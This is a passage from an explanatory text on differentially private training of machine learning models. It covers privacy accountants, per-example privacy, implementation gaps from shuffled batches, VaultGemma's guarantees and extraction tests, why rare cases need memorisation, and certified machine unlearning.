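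The ratios from successive steps multiply, so the losses add. For example, a step with a ratio of 1.5 followed by a step with a ratio of 0.8 gives a combined ratio of 1.2. The total loss is random because the noise is random, so the accountant has to bound the probability that the total is large.

As with the clinic's 100 counts, adding up the ε of each step gives far too high a total. Abadi and colleagues give an example with σ = 4, q = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, in which Alice's record enters about 100 batches. A single step has an ε of about 0.92 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for a record in the batch, and sampling lowers this to 0.015. Over 10,000 steps, these add up to 150, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. The best general composition theorem then available gave a total of 9.34, and their own method, the moments accountant, gave 1.26.

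For a range of positive numbers λ, the moments accountant computes the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × loss). A larger λ gives more weight to rare, large losses. The totals over all steps come from simple addition. A standard inequality then converts them into a guarantee:

δ = the smallest value, over all λ, of e^(total for λ − λε)

Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov introduced in 2017, expresses the same averages as a distance between two probability distributions. Accountants based on it became common, but like the original accountant, they describe the distribution of the loss by a set of averages. The final conversion therefore has to allow for every distribution with those averages, including some that are worse for privacy than the one DP-SGD produces.

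Newer accountants store the whole distribution of the privacy loss, recording the probability of each possible value on a fine grid. They combine training steps by convolution, the same calculation that gives the probabilities for the total of two dice from the probabilities for each die. They can then compute δ for any ε directly from the combined distribution. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the approach in modern accounting software, including the production libraries Opacus and dp-accounting.

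A better accountant can substantially lower the ε that can be proven. For 10,000 steps in a single pass through the data, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Chua and colleagues obtained an upper bound on ε of 3.43 from a Rényi accountant and 1.96 from one based on the privacy-loss distribution. The model and its protection are the same in both cases. With the better accountant, the clinic can prove a lower ε for the noise it has already added, or add less noise for the same proven ε.

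The resulting ε and δ still only summarize a distribution. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025) describes earlier work in which algorithms with the same ε and δ gave very different protection against reconstruction.

The bound from these accountants also covers an attacker who sees the noisy update at every step, whereas the clinic's insurer would see only the published final model. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai showed that, for randomly sampled batches, releasing only the final model does not improve the guarantee in general. A better guarantee requires extra assumptions about the loss function, such as convexity, which roughly means that the loss has a single valley and which neural networks do not satisfy.

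### Why many examples are better protected than ε suggests

The privacy accountant calculates each patient's privacy loss as if all of their gradients had norm C. This greatly overestimates the loss for many patients, because a record's gradient is usually short once the model predicts it well. A gradient of norm 0.1C is ten times smaller relative to the noise than one of norm C.

Yu and colleagues replaced the assumed norm with an estimate of each example's actual norm, which they updated during training, and added up the losses example by example. They applied this to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the individual values of ε were:

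| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth of examples, up to | 0.24 | 2.7 |
| Median | 0.43 | 6.7 |
| Average | 0.69 | 5.9 |
| Highest tenth of examples, from | 1.7 | 7.8 |

On CIFAR-10 the values ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, and about 35% of examples reached the worst case. On MNIST, which is much easier, only about 3% did.

The poorly protected examples tended to be those the model predicted poorly. On CIFAR-10, the average ε for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, was 44.2% higher than for cars, the class with the highest. In a task of predicting gender from photographs of faces, the average ε for the racial group with the lowest accuracy was 35.1% higher than for the group with the highest. Yu and colleagues warn that if a clinic tried to help such groups by giving their records more weight in training, the gap in privacy would widen.

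Their method treats the sequence of models that training produced as fixed and calculates how much those models could have revealed about Alice's record. But another run would have produced a different sequence, and the sequence depends partly on her data. *Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls this a weaker guarantee and derives one that allows for the randomness of the intermediate models.

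A record may also be safe because its gradient resembles many others. Alice's gradient might have norm C and yet closely resemble those of hundreds of other patients. Many batches without her would then produce nearly the same update as a batch with her, so someone who saw the update could learn little about her. Thudi and colleagues measure how much an example changes the update across the possible batches, and they repeat training several times to estimate the expected privacy loss at each step. For some examples, the resulting ε was more than ten times smaller than the standard one. Correctly classified examples were better protected than misclassified ones. With certain update rules, larger sampling rates even improved the protection of individual examples, contrary to the usual analysis, because large batches resemble one another more closely.

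Neither method lets the clinic promise Alice a smaller ε before training. Thudi and colleagues' bound compares one particular dataset with the same dataset minus one record. Unlike the ordinary guarantee, it does not cover an attacker who can influence the other records, perhaps by adding fake patients. The individual values also depend on private data, so the clinic cannot publish them directly. Yu and colleagues show that the clinic can tell Alice her own value without weakening other patients' privacy, or release averages and quantiles with a little noise.

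*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* describes the uneven protection as a by-product of how training usually goes, since DP-SGD is still designed to give everyone the same worst-case guarantee. This unevenness matters most for unusual patients. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that attacks succeed more often against outliers and proposes limiting their influence more tightly. Under plain DP-SGD, a patient with a rare disease should rely on the worst-case ε rather than the median.

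### When the code does not match the proof

The proof applies only if the software follows the procedure in the proof, and for years much of it has not. Loading randomly selected records from a very large database is slow, and chips and compilers designed for fixed batch sizes don't handle varying sizes well. Most programs therefore shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches. Abadi and colleagues did this in 2016, although their analysis assumed independent random sampling "for ease of analysis". Many later projects copied both the shuffling and the assumption.

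Chua and colleagues showed that ε can be much larger with shuffled batches than with random sampling. In their example with σ = 0.5, ε is at most 1.96 with random sampling but more than 10.99 with shuffling. Going through the records in a fixed order, without shuffling, gives 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy in this case. With σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for random sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

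Shuffling fails because the batches are not independent. Suppose every batch holds exactly 100 records. If an attacker works out that a batch contains 100 other patients, Alice cannot be in it. By eliminating batches this way, the attacker may find the one that must contain her record, so the random order no longer hides her. With random sampling, knowing who else is in a batch reveals nothing about whether Alice is in it. Her record may also be in several batches or, with a probability of about 37% over one pass through the data, in none.

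In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues extended the analysis to several passes through the data and found substantial gaps there too. They also developed a practical way to sample at random, in which the program sets a maximum batch size somewhat above the expected one. If it draws too few records, it fills the batch with dummy records of zero weight. In the rare case that it draws too many, it drops some at random, and a small correction to the accounting covers this. Many machines prepare the batches in parallel. At equal noise, models trained this way performed about as well as models trained with shuffling. At equal ε, random sampling gave better models when ε was small, even though the comparison used figures that were too favourable to shuffling. There is therefore little reason to shuffle and report the guarantee for random sampling.

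An outsider can sometimes detect such errors by an audit, which is a staged membership inference attack. The auditor chooses a target record and runs training many times, sometimes with the record and sometimes without it, and guesses each time from the result. If α is a safe upper estimate of the false positive rate, and β of the rate at which the auditor misses a record that was there, then the true ε is at least

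ln((1 − β − δ) / α)

or the same expression with α and β exchanged, whichever is larger. With α = 1% and β = 50%, this comes to about 3.9, and a claimed ε of 1 is refuted. Audits need many runs. Even with no false positives at all, it takes about 300 runs without the record to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) audited shuffled training in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*. In one experiment, they trained a small image classifier on pictures of clothing with a reported ε of 1. With batches of 100, the audit showed that the true ε was at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the audit's lower bound was only 0.96, which is consistent with the reported ε. Across the settings of published models, they found leakage of up to four times the reported ε.

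They also examined two flawed ways of shuffling. One shuffles only part of the data at a time, and the other forms the batches first and then shuffles their order. When the reported ε was 0.1, the audits showed that the actual ε was at least 0.29 for the first method and 1.00 for the second. Annamalai and colleagues found code of this kind in 2.6% of the public repositories for ordinary training that they searched. The gap between the reported and audited ε was largest with small batches and powerful attackers, who could choose gradients designed to reveal the target. A typical insurer could not do that, but a clinic that reports ε = 1 has claimed protection against such attackers too.

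Other errors are bugs in the code, and Annamalai and colleagues cite implementations where these severely weakened the protection, in some cases enough for realistic attacks. Balle and McKenna (2025) write in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* that DP-SGD is hard to implement both correctly and efficiently at the scale of modern models. Their library supplies tested code for clipping, noise, batches and accounting, and Google used parts of it to train VaultGemma, a differentially private language model. The library also lets users insert known records, called canaries, and measure how visible they are at each training step.

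### How little noise is too little

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, ask how far the noise can fall before meaningful worst-case privacy becomes impossible. Their theorem covers one pass through N shuffled records in M equal batches, where M divides N exactly. It assumes that the target's gradient reaches the clipping threshold, and that the attacker sees every noisy update and knows both the batch sizes and the sum of all the other clipped gradients. The neighbouring datasets differ in whether the target's record is real or a blank with zero gradient. Under these assumptions, at least one of two statements is true:

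σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or some attack has a true positive rate that exceeds its false positive rate by at least

½ × (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

In the proof, the attacker subtracts everything already known from each update, which leaves M numbers. These numbers are pure noise, except that one also contains Alice's gradient if her record is present. The attacker looks only at the largest number and answers that her record is present if that number is high enough.

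One pass through the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet in batches of 256 gives roughly M = 5,000. Without Alice's record, all 5,000 values are pure noise, and the largest exceeds 4.13 standard deviations of that noise in about 9% of runs. At σ = 0.242, the limit in the theorem, her gradient adds 4.13 standard deviations to one value. An attacker who answers "yes" when the largest value exceeds 4.13 will do so in about 54% of runs with her record, and more often if there is less noise. The limit falls very slowly as M grows, and is still 0.17 for 23 million batches.

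With random sampling, the limit on σ is the same, but the guaranteed gap between the two rates is about 37% smaller because Alice may never enter a batch.

Noise can exceed this limit and still give poor privacy. For CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, the limit is 0.29. With shuffled batches, noise of exactly that size gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass through the data and at least 219 after 25 passes.

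The theorem does not cover accuracy, so Ertan and van Dijk support their claim about accuracy with experiments. With batches of 128, noise at the limit reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 25 passes from 82.2% to 43.4%. With batches of 512, accuracy fell less, from 79.5% to 61.9%, because the program divides the noise by a larger number, even though the limit on σ is slightly higher. They tuned most training settings without noise and then kept them fixed, so these drops in accuracy are not the smallest achievable. The result is an obstacle to training with almost no noise, but it does not rule out a useful private model. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the strength of the assumed attacker, not to DP-SGD itself.

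### The cost of separate gradients

Ordinary training doesn't need Alice's individual gradient. The hardware computes the sum for the whole batch in one operation and stores one number per parameter. The simplest form of DP-SGD stores a separate gradient for every record. With a billion parameters and a batch of 32, that is 32 billion numbers, or 64 gigabytes at two bytes each.

One remedy is to divide a large batch into small groups, clip each record's gradient and add up the results group by group, and add the noise once at the end. This saves memory without changing the algorithm. Another is to go backwards through the network once to find only the norm of each record's gradient, which is all that clipping requires. The program then multiplies each record's loss by min(1, C/norm), and a second backward pass yields the sum of the clipped gradients directly.

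The remaining difficulty is computing the norms efficiently. One method, fast gradient clipping, builds each record's gradient one layer at a time. Another, ghost clipping, computes the norm by comparing all pairs of tokens in the text, without building the gradient. It is very efficient for short texts, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. A long patient history can easily reach 16,384 tokens. At that length, for a layer with 2,048 × 8,192 weights, fast gradient clipping needs about 17 million numbers per record, and ghost clipping needs about 537 million.

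Randomised clipping, which Ullah and colleagues published in May 2026, estimates the norm instead. The program multiplies the gradient's components by a small number of random vectors, 32 in their experiments, and infers the norm from the size of the results. For the same text and layer, this takes about 0.8 million numbers, which grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Errors in the estimate can weaken privacy. Suppose C is 1 and the true norm of Alice's gradient is 1.2, but the estimate is 0.9. The program doesn't clip the gradient, so her record changes the sum by more than the noise was meant to cover. Ullah and colleagues therefore prove a guarantee that accounts for the distribution of these errors, and they find that it requires only slightly different noise from exact clipping. They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters,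 on long texts. It performed about as well as exact clipping, while using up to 40% less memory and half the computation for the largest linear layer.

Catal and colleagues fine-tuned six code-writing models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters and found that DP-SGD had no significant effect on training time or energy use. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, so there were far fewer gradients to clip. Their dataset was also small, at 1,346 files. A clinic could fine-tune an existing language model on its notes in the same way, but the privacy guarantee would cover only those notes, not any text about Alice that the original model had already learned from.

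## Which unit is protected, and what attacks recover from a private model

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient separately. An example can be a stretch of text, a whole document or everything that one patient contributed, and the clinic's choice is the privacy unit. Neighbouring datasets differ in one unit, so ε limits the effect of one unit, and the guarantee is much weaker for several.

### A sequence, a document or a person

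Suppose Alice's file at a clinic has 20 documents: a long discharge summary and 19 short notes. If the clinic trains a language model on fixed-length sequences of 1,024 tokens, the summary fills five sequences and each note fits into one, so her file takes up 24. Training with ε = 2 per person guarantees ε = 2 for the whole file. With ε = 2 per document, group privacy guarantees only ε = 40 for the file, and with ε = 2 per sequence, only ε = 48. The clinic could advertise all three models with "ε = 2", but only the per-person guarantee usefully limits an attack that looks for her whole file.

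Medical images raise the same problem. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), the protected unit is one X-ray. One model has ε = 7.93 for each chest X-ray in its pretraining data, so a patient with five X-rays in that data has a weaker guarantee of about ε = 40.

The number of examples per person can also vary widely. In *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024), Chua, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on emails from the Enron Corporation. The median sender had two records in the training set, the average was 13.2, and one sender had 5,049. Even at ε = 0.1 per record, group privacy would give that sender an ε of about 505, compared with 0.2 for the median sender.

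Researchers have tested two ways of giving every sender the same protection. The first keeps at most k records per sender and adds enough noise to hide k records together. The second changes DP-SGD so that each step draws a batch of senders, averages the gradients of a few records from each sender, and clips each average to norm C. One sender can then move the sum by at most C, however many emails that sender wrote.

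Protecting whole senders made the model noticeably worse. Chua and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. With ten records per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. At ε = 1, keeping only five records per sender gave a slightly better 34.3, because the benefit of less noise outweighed the loss of data, but keeping two gave 35.7. On a set of book summaries, where the unit was a book, perplexity rose much less, from 25.6 without privacy to 27.3 at ε = 1.

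The clinic can use a person as its unit because it knows which notes belong to Alice. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide to private synthetic data, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) call the unit paramount for understanding a guarantee and discuss how hard it is to choose one for text. Nobody has a list of all the web pages that mention Alice, and an email thread contains information about several people.

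### VaultGemma

Google faced this difficulty with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model it released in September 2025. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the team used DP-SGD throughout pretraining. The data was the same 13-trillion-token mixture used to train an earlier model, Gemma 2 27B, and consisted mostly of English web documents, code and scientific articles.

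The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not for each document. To use the hardware efficiently, the program packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. It also sampled higher-quality sources more often, so a document could enter the mixture up to seven times, though the number was below three for most sources, and each copy counts as a separate unit.

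For a document that fits into one sequence and appears seven times, group privacy gives ε = 14, and δ grows to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. That is useless against membership inference. It still protects a secret that is hard to guess: the chance that a single guess based on the model yields Alice's random nine-digit insurance number would be at most about 0.12%. From thirteen copies on, the general theorem guarantees nothing. (Sharper group bounds exist for DP-SGD in particular, so the true protection is somewhat better.)

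Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain the guarantee less formally in *VaultGemma*, the post that announced the model. They write that if a fact occurs in only one training sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", whereas it can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. The first claim is right for a fact that nobody could guess but too strong for a yes-or-no fact, because ε = 2 allows one sequence to make an answer 7.4 times as likely. Sinha and McKenna also say that a user-level guarantee would be better wherever the data can be matched to users.

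Training ran for 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. It processed about 53 trillion tokens, and each sequence entered about four batches on average. With a billion parameters, the noise vector is about 19,000 times as long as the clipping threshold C. The batches had to be so large because the sum of their clipped gradients, which can reach nearly 518,000C, must be large relative to the noise.

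δ should be far below one divided by the number of protected units, which here are sequences. Thirteen trillion tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, and δ is slightly above one divided by that number. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the small δ suggests, although Gaussian noise makes this less alarming.

### Two extraction tests

The VaultGemma team ran the standard extraction test on roughly a million pieces of training text, spread evenly over the sources. They prompted the model with 50 tokens from each piece and compared its output with the next 50. They counted an exact match as exact memorisation, and an output that differed by up to 10% as approximate memorisation. They detected neither, though the same test did find memorisation in every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy. For text sampled this way, zero matches in a million means the true rate is probably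 below three in a million.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead started from an existing benchmark of 15,000 sequences that language models are likely to memorise, taken from the Pile, a large public text collection. Each sequence occurs at least five times in the Pile, and its first half has only one continuation there. The selection excluded sequences whose endings merely repeat themselves or already appear in the prompt. After converting the text to VaultGemma's tokens, they had 14,460 usable sequences.

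| Share of sequences completed | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly, in one attempt | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| With at most 10% of tokens wrong, in one attempt | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Exactly, in the best of five attempts | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| Exactly, with 75 tokens to complete | 4.3% | 7.8% |

In one attempt, VaultGemma completed about 30% fewer sequences exactly than Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on similar data without differential privacy. Some of that difference may come from Gemma 2 2B having twice as many parameters, since larger models usually memorise more. But Llama 3.2 1B, a non-private model of VaultGemma's size from another company, completed 10.7%, which suggests that private training did help.

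Finding zero matches in a million samples is consistent with the 7.6% on the benchmark. A uniform sample from a huge collection consists mostly of text that occurs once, and VaultGemma's guarantee is strongest for such text. If a share s of Google's samples resembled the benchmark and VaultGemma completed 7.6% of those, the expected number of matches in a million would be 76,000 × s. That number stays below three if fewer than about 40 samples in a million resemble the benchmark, which is plausible because the benchmark consists of text chosen for being easy to extract.

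The completions do not refute the guarantee either. One of the texts that VaultGemma completed contained a cryptographic hash, a long string of random-looking characters, in a line of code that many web pages use to load a common software library. The chance of guessing the rest of the string is far below one in 10²⁰. If the string had been in only five training sequences, the guarantee would allow at most one training run in about 2.6 million to produce a model that completes it. With twelve sequences, the limit rises to 46% of runs. So the string was almost certainly in many more than five sequences. Two web pages would supply enough sequences if the program had sampled each of them seven times.

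A line of library code and the standard text at the top of a software file are harmless, but the same calculation applies to a letter about Alice posted on a dozen websites. Google's test provides good evidence about text that occurs once but almost none about that letter.

### Whether the completions are memorised

Nobody outside Google can check whether a particular sequence was in VaultGemma's training data. Diwan and colleagues knew that their sequences were in the Pile. Text that is common there is probably common on the web too, but this is an inference.

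Models can also complete text they never saw in that form. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu and colleagues filtered texts out of the training data and found that models still completed some of them word for word. Their examples include the list of American presidents with terms of office, a calendar that runs from one December day to the next, and the alphabet. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats this experiment on OLMo 2 1B, which is about the size of VaultGemma. Many of the texts this model completed were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions.

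Some of VaultGemma's 7.6% may therefore be text the model could predict without having memorised it. Excluding repetitive endings removes the simplest cases but not lists or templates. The model could not predict a random-looking hash without memorising it, so at least part of the result is real memorisation. Measuring how much would require a comparison with models trained without those sequences, as in the counterfactual definition.

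A second experiment by Diwan and colleagues provides weaker evidence. They sent VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "You can reach Mark at phone number:" and searched the web for the personal details in its answers. In two cases the details belonged to a real person. They point out that this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation. The prompts also combined six templates with ten first names, so only 60 were different. Because they always took the model's most probable next token, a repeated prompt gave the same answer, and the 1% they report is not a rate over 200 independent attempts. One of the two cases was a council employee whose details are publicly available and may well appear on many pages. The experiment shows that a private model can output real contact details, which its guarantee never excluded.

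### The cost in accuracy

VaultGemma is far less capable than Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of its size. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2 and Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, they scored 51.8 and 71.3. Privacy may not account for the entire gap, because Gemma 3 is a newer design than the Gemma 2 recipe behind VaultGemma. VaultGemma's developers compare it to GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. GPT-2 scored 6.0 on TriviaQA and 51.1 on ARC-Easy, but it beat VaultGemma by 47.9 to 39.1 on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description.

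In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of computing power in private training. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. Performance depended mainly on model size, the number of training steps, and the noise-batch ratio, which is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. A privacy accountant gives the ratio required for a particular ε, dataset and batch size, so they could predict the loss for combinations they had never trained.

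Private training works best with much smaller models and much larger batches. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was around 100 million parameters, compared with around 10 billion without privacy. The usual advice for non-private training is about 20 training tokens per parameter. For private training with ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues found that 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter typically worked well. VaultGemma's 53 trillion tokens come to about 53,000 per parameter.

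With a fixed number of people and a fixed ε, more computing power eventually stops lowering the loss. With 100 million people contributing one sequence each and ε = 1, the loss levelled off at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Lowering it further would have required more people or a larger ε. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives up most of the formal protection, the best balance of tokens and parameters was closer to the balance for ε = 1 than to the one for training without privacy.

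These laws come from models that fill in missing words, a somewhat different task from VaultGemma's. But the VaultGemma team refitted the laws for its own model and predicted that model's final loss to within 1%, which strongly supports the method.

The amount of data here means the number of privacy units, which matters for the clinic because it has only a million patients. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well could take a billion people's data at an ε of about 10. If the clinic protected each patient as one unit and used batches as large as VaultGemma's, Alice would be in about half of all batches, and random sampling would do little to hide her. Using sequences as units would give the clinic many more units and a better model, but Alice would get a weaker guarantee.

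VaultGemma still seems to be the largest language model pretrained privately from start to finish. In a June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented it as proof that private training works at production scale. Researchers were still using it as their privately pretrained model in September 2026.

### False statements

Those researchers were Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles and let them write the text. A second language model then split each text into separate claims and checked them against the real article. The average percentages of supported claims were:

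| Topic of the articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Random selection | 22.0 | 28.7 | 26.6 | 17.6 |

The science row is the most surprising. VaultGemma was no more accurate than GPT-2, even though VaultGemma probably trained on these articles and GPT-2, which is older than all of them, cannot have. However, many of the scientific concepts are older than the articles, so GPT-2 may have learned about them elsewhere.

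Ramesh and colleagues suggest that noise flattens a model's predictions, moving probability from the correct next word to a wider range of alternatives. They illustrate this with a simple model, a table that counts which word follows which in a set of invented statements. When they added noise to the counts, word pairs that had never occurred received some probability, and the share of false statements the model produced rose with the noise. The large models they fine-tuned privately also made flatter predictions. So a private model that has failed to learn a fact may still produce an answer, which may be wrong.

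They also tested how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it, by fine-tuning a pretrained GPT-2 on invented facts that appeared between one and 60 times per pass through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions, and at ε = 13 or less it learned none. These thresholds are higher than large datasets require, because the experiment used only about 580 statements per pass and hiding one of them took a lot of noise relative to the signal from the others. VaultGemma, trained on billions of sequences, learned many facts at ε = 2.

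### Why rare cases need memorisation

Better algorithms could reduce the noise needed for a given ε, but some loss of accuracy would remain. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why with a simple model of data. The population consists of many small groups, such as patients with the same unusual combination of symptoms. Everyone in a group has the same correct label, here a diagnosis, but one group's label reveals little about another's. A few groups are common and a great many are rare, a pattern called a long tail.

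Suppose Alice is the only patient in the training set with her combination of symptoms. About one patient in a million may have this combination, in which case a set of a million records would be expected to contain one, and future patients will have it at a similar rate. Memorising Alice's diagnosis then helps the model diagnose them. Alternatively, the combination may be so rare that the clinic will never see it again, and memorising her diagnosis is useless. The training program cannot distinguish these possibilities from a single case. In a long-tailed population, the first is common enough that the most accurate strategy is to memorise every such case, including the useless ones.

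Feldman proves a lower bound on the average error:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a group, given that exactly one of its members is in the training set. His example has 50,000 groups, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only ones from their group. A model that fails to learn them has an error about 7 percentage points above the minimum. With ten possible labels, that minimum would be about 15%.

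Because differential privacy limits memorisation, it also limits how often a model can get these cases right. With ten equally likely diagnoses, the limit rises from 27% at ε = 1 to 74% at ε = 2. Above ε = 2.3 there is no limit, so Feldman's theorem predicts no loss of accuracy for a clinic that trains at ε = 8, and any such loss must have other causes.

The limit is much tighter when there are more possible answers. Suppose a trivia question has a thousand equally plausible answers and only one training sequence contains the correct one. At ε = 2, the model can answer correctly at most 0.7% of the time. Research cannot narrow the gap between private and non-private models for facts like this unless the facts appear in more sequences or ε rises, although Sinha and McKenna expect it to narrow the gap in general.

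If three patients had Alice's symptoms, an ε of 1 per patient would allow an ε of 3 for the group, which no longer limits the accuracy when there are ten possible diagnoses. Private training can therefore learn a disease that several patients share, just as VaultGemma could learn a line of code that appears on many web pages. DP-SGD treats useful repetition the same way as many copies of a private letter.

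The argument depends on the long tail and on labels that are hard to infer from other groups. Alice's record matters less if the model could diagnose her from a textbook description of her disease. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports supporting experiments on images and text, but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. It also warns that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorising rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

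Feldman's model also predicts that limiting memorisation reduces accuracy more for smaller populations. He compares two populations with 5,000 groups each, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. If no example's memorisation may exceed 0.5, which reduces accuracy as much as privacy at ε of about 1.8, the error rises by 1.5 percentage points in the first population and 3.5 in the second. The same limit on a dataset containing both would therefore reduce accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller population. He suggests that a larger ε for the smaller population could even out the losses, if the gain in accuracy justifies the added risk. Patients with rare diseases would then get better diagnoses from the model but weaker protection, although membership attacks already succeed more often against unusual patients.

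## What machine unlearning requires, and when private training already meets it

Private training limits every patient's influence in advance, which reduces accuracy even if no patient ever asks to have their record removed. Unlearning postpones the work until a patient asks. When Alice's request arrives, the clinic deletes her record from the database and runs a removal procedure on the model. The usual way to judge the result is to compare the updated model with one trained only on the other 999,999 records.

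### Exact and certified unlearning

The forget set contains the records that the clinic must remove, and the retained data are the rest. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed the strictest standard, known as exact unlearning, in 2015. As *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) restates it, a removal succeeds if the resulting model has the same distribution as a model retrained from scratch without the forget set.

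The standard refers to a distribution because two training runs on identical data end with different weights. The removal procedure only has to match how often retraining would produce each possible model. Nobody can therefore verify exact unlearning from one set of weights. Retraining from scratch meets the standard by definition, but for a large model it can take about as much compute as the original training.

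Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relaxed the standard by borrowing ε and δ from differential privacy. Let A be the training procedure and M the removal procedure, which receives the trained model, the dataset D and the record x. M achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal if

Pr[M(A(D), D, x) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without x) in S] + δ

for every dataset D, every record x in D and every set S of models, and if the inequality also holds with the two probabilities exchanged. With ε and δ both zero, this is exact unlearning. At ε = 0.1, an outcome that retraining would produce in 1% of runs occurs in about 0.9% to 1.1% of removals, give or take δ.

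The limits on membership inference carry over. Suppose the insurer sees only the changed model and tries to work out whether the clinic removed Alice's record or never had it. At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the insurer can recognise a removal at most 2.7% of the time, plus δ. (An insurer who kept a copy of the old model can learn more.)

Ayush Sekhari and colleagues proposed a variant in 2021 that much of the later theory uses. It covers forget sets of up to m records. The removal procedure receives the forget set, the model and some stored side information, which may be the whole dataset, a short summary of it or nothing. The comparison model also passes through the removal procedure, with an empty request, so if the procedure adds noise, both models have it.

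Neither definition requires the model to be accurate. Under the second, a procedure that responds to every request, including an empty one, by setting all the weights to zero would achieve exact unlearning. A guarantee is therefore useful only if the model still works afterwards.

### Why nearly equal weights are not enough

It would be simpler to require that the changed weights be close to the retrained ones. Guo and colleagues show with a small regression why this fails. Take a model with three weights that multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. The training set has three examples:

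| Example | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |

Only example 3 affects the third weight. If training starts with all weights at zero, the third weight ends at about 3 with example 3 and stays at exactly zero without it.

Suppose a removal procedure shrinks the third weight to 0.001. The weights and predictions are then almost the same as after retraining, but anyone who sees that the third weight isn't zero knows that example 3 was in the training set. Let S be the set of models whose third weight is not zero. The probability of S is 1 after the removal and 0 after retraining, so the definition holds only if δ is 1, however large ε is.

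Noise solves the problem if it is added to both models. The two sets of weights differ by 0.001, so the Gaussian formula used for the clinic's count gives a standard deviation of about 0.0048 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. With that much noise on every weight, a third weight of 0.001 is very weak evidence about example 3, and the predictions are hardly any worse. Most certified methods similarly bring the weights close to the retrained ones, then use noise to hide the remaining difference. Guo and colleagues add the noise to the loss function during training.

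### How the definition differs from differential privacy

The two inequalities look alike, and both must hold for every dataset. They compare different things, however:

| | Differential privacy | Certified unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| One model | trained on D | trained on D, then changed to remove x |
| The other model | trained on D without x | trained on D without x |
| When the procedure learns which record matters | never | when the request arrives |
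| Records protected | all of them | those removed |

Differential privacy compares the results of running one procedure on two datasets. Certified unlearning compares the result of training with Alice's record and then removing its influence to the result of training only on the retained data.

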